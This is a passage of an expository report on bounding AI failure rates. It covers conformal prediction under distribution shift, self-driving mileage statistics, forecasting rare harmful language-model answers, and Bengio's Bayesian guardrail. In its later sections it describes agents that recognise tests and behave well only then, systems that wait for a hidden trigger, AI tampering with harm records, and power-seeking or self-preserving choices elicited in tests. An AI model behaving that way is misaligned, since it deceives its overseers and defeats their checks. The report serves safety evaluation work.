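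Gui and colleagues prove that this loss of day-to-day accuracy on stable data appears when the permitted gap between average coverage and the target shrinks faster than 1/√T. If the permitted gap shrinks more slowly, a method can use ordinary split conformal prediction and intervene only when the gap is about to exceed the limit. On stable data, its day-to-day accuracy is about as good as split conformal prediction's. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size keeps the gap within a limit that shrinks as 1/T, which is faster than 1/√T, so its coverage continues to fluctuate however long the data remain stable.

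*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small batch of new labels instead of continuous feedback. One part of the batch trains an audit model, which predicts whether the old classifier's answer is right. If the classifier diagnoses a fracture and the audit model gives that diagnosis a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for a fracture and 30% for no fracture. The other part sets the conformal threshold for these new probabilities.

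Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue slides, with 90% from the original hospital and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method they compared reached 90% coverage overall. But standard conformal prediction covered too few of the cases where the old classifier was unreliable. The audited version covered more of them, with prediction sets of about the same average size.

The overall guarantee makes no assumption about how the old and new distributions differ, because the new labels provide information that Han and colleagues showed unlabelled scans cannot. But it holds only while future patients are exchangeable with those in the new batch, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet extended the method to data that keep changing. With 200 labels, which the 21st hospital would produce in two days, an even split leaves only 100 cases for setting the threshold, and true coverage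 could easily be three points above or below 90%. The audit model may also perform poorly when trained on so few cases.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm limits harm only if the hospital acts on it, so the hospital needs to decide beforehand who will respond and how. The classifier can abstain on an unusual scan and send the case to a radiologist. If a two-sample or disagreement test finds a shift, the hospital can label more cases before changing anything else. For example, raising the labelled share from 10% to 50% would let it detect a rise in the error rate to 8% in less than a day, after about 23 extra errors. If the shift turns out to be harmless, the hospital's only loss is the cost of the extra labels.

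If labelled outcomes show a rise in error, continuing to use the classifier during the investigation results in about 30 extra errors a day at an 8% error rate. The hospital could fall back on radiologists for all scans if it has kept enough of them available. The developers could then use the new labels to recalibrate or retrain the classifier and calculate a new bound. If they cannot get the error rate below 10%, the hospital has to withdraw the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a committee regularly review the alerts. They also mention running a model in the background without using its answers, which would let the hospital test a repaired classifier without exposing patients to its mistakes.

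None of these responses helps if even the first failure is unacceptable. The hospital then needs protection that works before the first case. Even if every diagnosis suddenly became wrong, the sequential test with a threshold of 20 would raise an alarm only after seven labelled errors. With 10% of cases labelled, about 70 patients would have received a wrong diagnosis by then. A hospital might accept that for minor fractures, but not for a system that sets radiation doses without a human check, where a single error could kill someone. An out-of-distribution score could stop some of those errors before they reach a patient, but only when the input scores as unusual.

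## Bounding rare, severe failures of general-purpose AI

A bound on the average error rate is of little use when even one failure is unacceptable. This is often the case for general-purpose AI systems, such as language models. They handle millions of requests, and most of their mistakes do little harm, but one answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more damage than all their other mistakes combined.

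Suppose developers run 10,000 tests and see no severe failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 3,000 severe failures in 10 million uses. To be 95% confident that 10 million uses would produce no more than one severe failure on average, the developers would need 30 million tests without a failure. To be 95% confident that those uses have at least a 95% chance of producing no severe failure, they would need about 580 million.

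The ranking argument leads to a similar conclusion. If the 10,000 tests and the 10 million uses are exchangeable, the worst outcome is equally likely to occur in any of the 10,010,000, so the chance that it occurs during testing is about 1 in 1,000. The tests will therefore almost certainly miss it, even if conditions don't change between testing and use.

### Failure-free miles

This problem arose with self-driving cars before it arose with language models. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. For the case with no failures, they used the calculation behind the rule of three.

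American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars had fatal crashes at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe failures are easier to bound because they are more common. There were 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that.

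Driving enough miles is less of an obstacle now. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reported that Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. According to EVwire, a trade newsletter, Waymo's March 2026 safety update covered more than 220 million miles. At its current pace of over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would cover the remaining 55 million in about 14 weeks.

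But 275 million miles support the claim only if nobody died in them and the conditions stayed the same. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. A fleet that changes its software or enters new cities while driving those miles doesn't meet this assumption.

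Waymo reported in June 2026 that its safety record had held up in one new city, Atlanta. Over 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that deployed an airbag and 86% fewer that caused an injury than its benchmark for human drivers. Both differences were statistically significant. The cars had no crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 1.2 expected for a typical human driver. This last result shows little about the risk of such crashes, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none over that distance.

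### What past safe operation supports after a change

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how much evidence, if any, a system's record in old conditions provides about its performance in new ones. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. In the conservative version, an assessor makes only a few judgements, and the method calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them gives after the update. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions earlier work that applied the approach to a system moved to a new environment.

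*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios, and equally confident of the same bound for summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car does no worse in summer than in winter. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

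After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, their method gives 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving raises confidence less and less, because the assessor's judgements limit how high it can go.

These confidence levels appear too high. One prior that agrees with the judgements gives an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence under this prior is only 82.7%, so the lowest confidence over all permitted priors can't be as high as 84.4%. The example is therefore better evidence that old records have limited value than of how much value they have.

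The judgement that summer is no worse has to come from outside the driving record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%. If all failures occur in adverse scenarios, and these are no more dangerous than before, the overall failure rate falls by about a third. But if low sun made adverse scenarios twice as dangerous in summer, the overall rate would rise by 29%. The same judgement would be hard to defend for a language model that has only answered questions and is about to gain control of a computer, because controlling a computer makes new kinds of failure possible.

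Another approach is to expand deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and co-workers that bounds the chance of failure over a limited period. Operators can then start small and extend the deployment as safe experience accumulates. For example, if the failure rate is at most 0.03% after 10,000 failure-free uses, the next 500 uses have at least an 86% chance of producing no failure. This is a much more modest claim than one about 10 million uses, but it still assumes that the next 500 resemble the first 10,000.

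The record also has to contain enough detail to distinguish types of mistake. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a car's safety monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two unnecessary interventions and two missed hazards. A log of only the total doesn't show how many hazards the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it conservatively.

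Correlated failures cause a similar problem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Suppose the 10,000 tests of a language model consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the model fails on either every version of a question or none. The developers then have only 100 independent tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%.

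### Extrapolating from tests to deployment

Developers can learn more from the same tests if they measure how close each one came to a failure. A language model's answers vary, so the same query might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and use it to forecast failures that no test has produced:

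1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own outputs or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries that score at least ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point gives the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries.

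The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which makes the relation in step 3 approximately straight at high scores. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by the same factor.

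Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and should shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. It should therefore be 4.5 among 10,000 queries, a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and 1.9 among 10 million, a probability of about 1.3%. The factor is estimated from the ten highest scores, so the forecast is sensitive to chance variation in them. For 10 million queries, a factor of 0.7 would give a forecast of 3.6%, and a factor of 0.8 would give 0.35%.

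Many small probabilities can also add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 10 million queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10 million, this is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

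However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of the errors were no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were also too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases. The Gumbel forecast is better, but developers can't treat it as an upper bound without adding a margin.

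In these tests, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

They also tested whether instructions to act as, for example, a sales or medical assistant would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad action were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no test instruction has made the model choose the bad action more than half the time, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

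All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of queries, and they note that attackers may adapt and that people may find new uses for a model. Suppose 1 in 1,000 deployment queries uses a new trick that succeeds 10% of the time. Ten million queries would produce about 1,000 harmful answers from this trick, and a forecast based on older queries would include none of them.

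### Estimating failures too rare to find

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to measure a small elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, samples answers from that version, and corrects for how much more likely it is than the original to give each answer. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in five. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer will appear about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 1/2,000, because the original is 2,000 times less likely to give that answer, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the original were sampled 500 times instead, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing that answer.

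This method estimates the risk for one query, so developers still have to know which queries to examine. The unsafe version also has to produce the kinds of harm the original can. If it rarely gives a harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, 500 samples could easily miss that answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating the risk of catastrophic failure without finding an input that causes one. If only one input in a trillion causes a catastrophe, a very large search will probably miss it, but the structure of the neural network may show that such an input could exist. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

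The independence assumption greatly affects this result, because the probability would be 1% if the same cause activated all 20 features. One of the centre's proposed methods describes the activity in each layer of the network with bell curves and calculates how they change from layer to layer. The centre explains that this can lose information about how activities are related. In its example, a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results match. They always match, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

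The centre reports that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. It also accepts that accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are probably computationally infeasible. It aims only to distinguish a system that would deliberately cause harm in some circumstances from one that wouldn't. A deliberately harmful system should have a much higher probability of catastrophe, so even a rough estimate might reveal the difference.

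### The most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

Developers can bound the risk of each action just before the system takes it, instead of estimating one overall failure rate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that does this. It considers many hypotheses about how the world works, drops those that the data have made implausible, and blocks an action if the chance of harm is too high under any remaining hypothesis.

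Suppose there are four hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 25%. The posterior probability is what remains after taking the data into account.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 50% |

The guardrail goes through the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least a share α of the running total, which includes that hypothesis and all the more probable ones. If δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, α must be less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With δ = 10% and a prior of 25%, α must be below 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. At α = 0.02, the guardrail keeps C, whose 9% is more than 2% of the running total of 99%, and drops D, whose 1% is less than 2% of 100%. The bound on the chance of harm is therefore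 20%, whereas the average weighted by posterior probability would be 2.7%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the action if it used the bound and allow it if it used the average.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis is never dropped, however long the system runs, so the highest risk predicted by any remaining hypothesis is always at least the true risk. This holds even if the data are dependent or their distribution changes. They also give a version for independent data, which uses the single hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, again C in the example. That version is valid only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount.

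Both versions require the true hypothesis to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. A longer list is more likely to include the true hypothesis but also makes the bound more conservative. With 1,000 hypotheses of equal prior probability, α would have to be below 0.0001. If the posterior probabilities still matched the table, the guardrail would keep D, and the bound would rise to 50%.

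The method can cover conditions absent from the past data, because a hypothesis can make predictions about them. For example, the guardrail could keep two hypotheses, one that the diagnostic classifier does well on children and one that it fails on them, and use the pessimistic one. But the developers have to think of the pessimistic hypothesis and give it a prior probability without help from the adult data.

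Keeping several hypotheses is a clear advantage when harm may go unrecorded, for instance because an AI system has tampered with the records. As long as the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "the records show harm" fit the data equally well. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both interpretations, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true hypothesis.

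Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game with 1,024 hypotheses. A simulated agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. With a small α, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions but blocked almost every action. With a large α, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%.

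Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If an agent takes 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful result is 93%. A real system would also need far more hypotheses, and a neural network would have to approximate their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of these approximation errors as an unsolved problem.

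### Whether an agent's tests resemble its deployment

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing severe harm and a task takes 1,000 actions, the risk per task is about 9.5%. A test of single actions therefore doesn't support the same claim about whole tasks. Each action can also change what the agent encounters next, so a short test may miss situations that arise late in a long task.

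A more serious problem is that the agent might recognise a test. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls this the most concerning reason why a system that passes its tests may still be dangerous, since the system could have a temporary incentive to behave well. Suppose an agent would cause severe harm in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 10,000 tests, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so there is a 90% chance that the developers see none. They would then calculate an upper limit of 0.03% and expect at most 3,000 severe failures in 10 million real tasks, but about 10,000 would occur.

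Optimistic assumptions are much harder to defend here than in the earlier case of children's diagnoses. Nothing selects those diagnoses to make a classifier fail, but the agent's failures would be concentrated in the conditions that the tests leave out. The Alignment Research Center describes an extreme case, in which no number of ordinary tests would reveal the failure because the system waits for an event that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

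The centre suggests adding random noise to test inputs, or using other AI systems to generate more realistic dangerous inputs. Both methods widen the range of tested conditions, but neither guarantees that the trigger will be among them. The centre hopes eventually to use any information the system itself contains about its future inputs. This would help in the extreme case, because a system that waits for an event must be able to recognise it.

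A test in an isolated environment also assumes that the agent can't affect real systems. If a mistake in the set-up leaves a real system within reach, the test becomes a deployment without the safeguards that developers would normally require. An agent told that its environment is simulated might also treat a real computer as part of the exercise. Developers therefore need to check the isolation separately, ideally with controls that the agent can't change. They should also record any action outside the agent's authorised scope as a failure, even if the agent completes its task, because a high success rate could otherwise hide the most important of these failures.

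### Whether worst-case guarantees are possible

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has argued that powerful AI systems need worst-case guarantees because a single failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. He is mainly concerned with failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm, rather than ordinary mistakes, so the goal is less demanding than perfect performance. But critics doubt that developers could ever know they had met it. A search that finds no dangerous inputs doesn't show that none exist.

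David Dalrymple and co-authors propose replacing the search with an argument that covers every input. Bengio and colleagues say the proposal needs a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system could cause them. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

Such arguments already work for simple properties. Suppose software limits a radiation machine to 2 units per treatment, whatever dose an AI system recommends. Engineers can prove that the software never sets a dose above 2 units, even for scans unlike any in the historical data. Determining whether 2 units is safe for a particular child still requires medical knowledge.

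Critics argue that this kind of proof is infeasible for complex real environments. A world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, far too many to check one at a time. A verifier can group similar states and assume the worst within each group, but large groups produce very high bounds. Critics also doubt that anyone can write a complete specification of harm. If the verifier has to rely on human judgements instead, it may need far more than people can give.

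Supporters reply that a high bound can still be correct. If the verifier can't show that a system is safe enough, the developers don't release it, and the result is a lost opportunity instead of a catastrophe. This answers the objection about high bounds but not the one about the specification, because a proof gives no protection against a harm that the specification leaves out. Like an uncertainty set, the world model may also omit a condition that occurs in deployment, in which case the proof doesn't cover that condition.

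For now, developers can more easily guarantee a limit on what an agent can do than on how it will behave. Suppose an agent can spend money only from an account that holds $1,000, and the bank rejects any payment above the balance. The agent can't spend more than $1,000, even if it recognises every test and fails in every new condition. That limit doesn't cover other harms, such as publishing private data, so the developers would need a separate restriction for each kind of access. Every restriction also makes the agent less useful, and a general-purpose agent is valuable largely because it can do many things.
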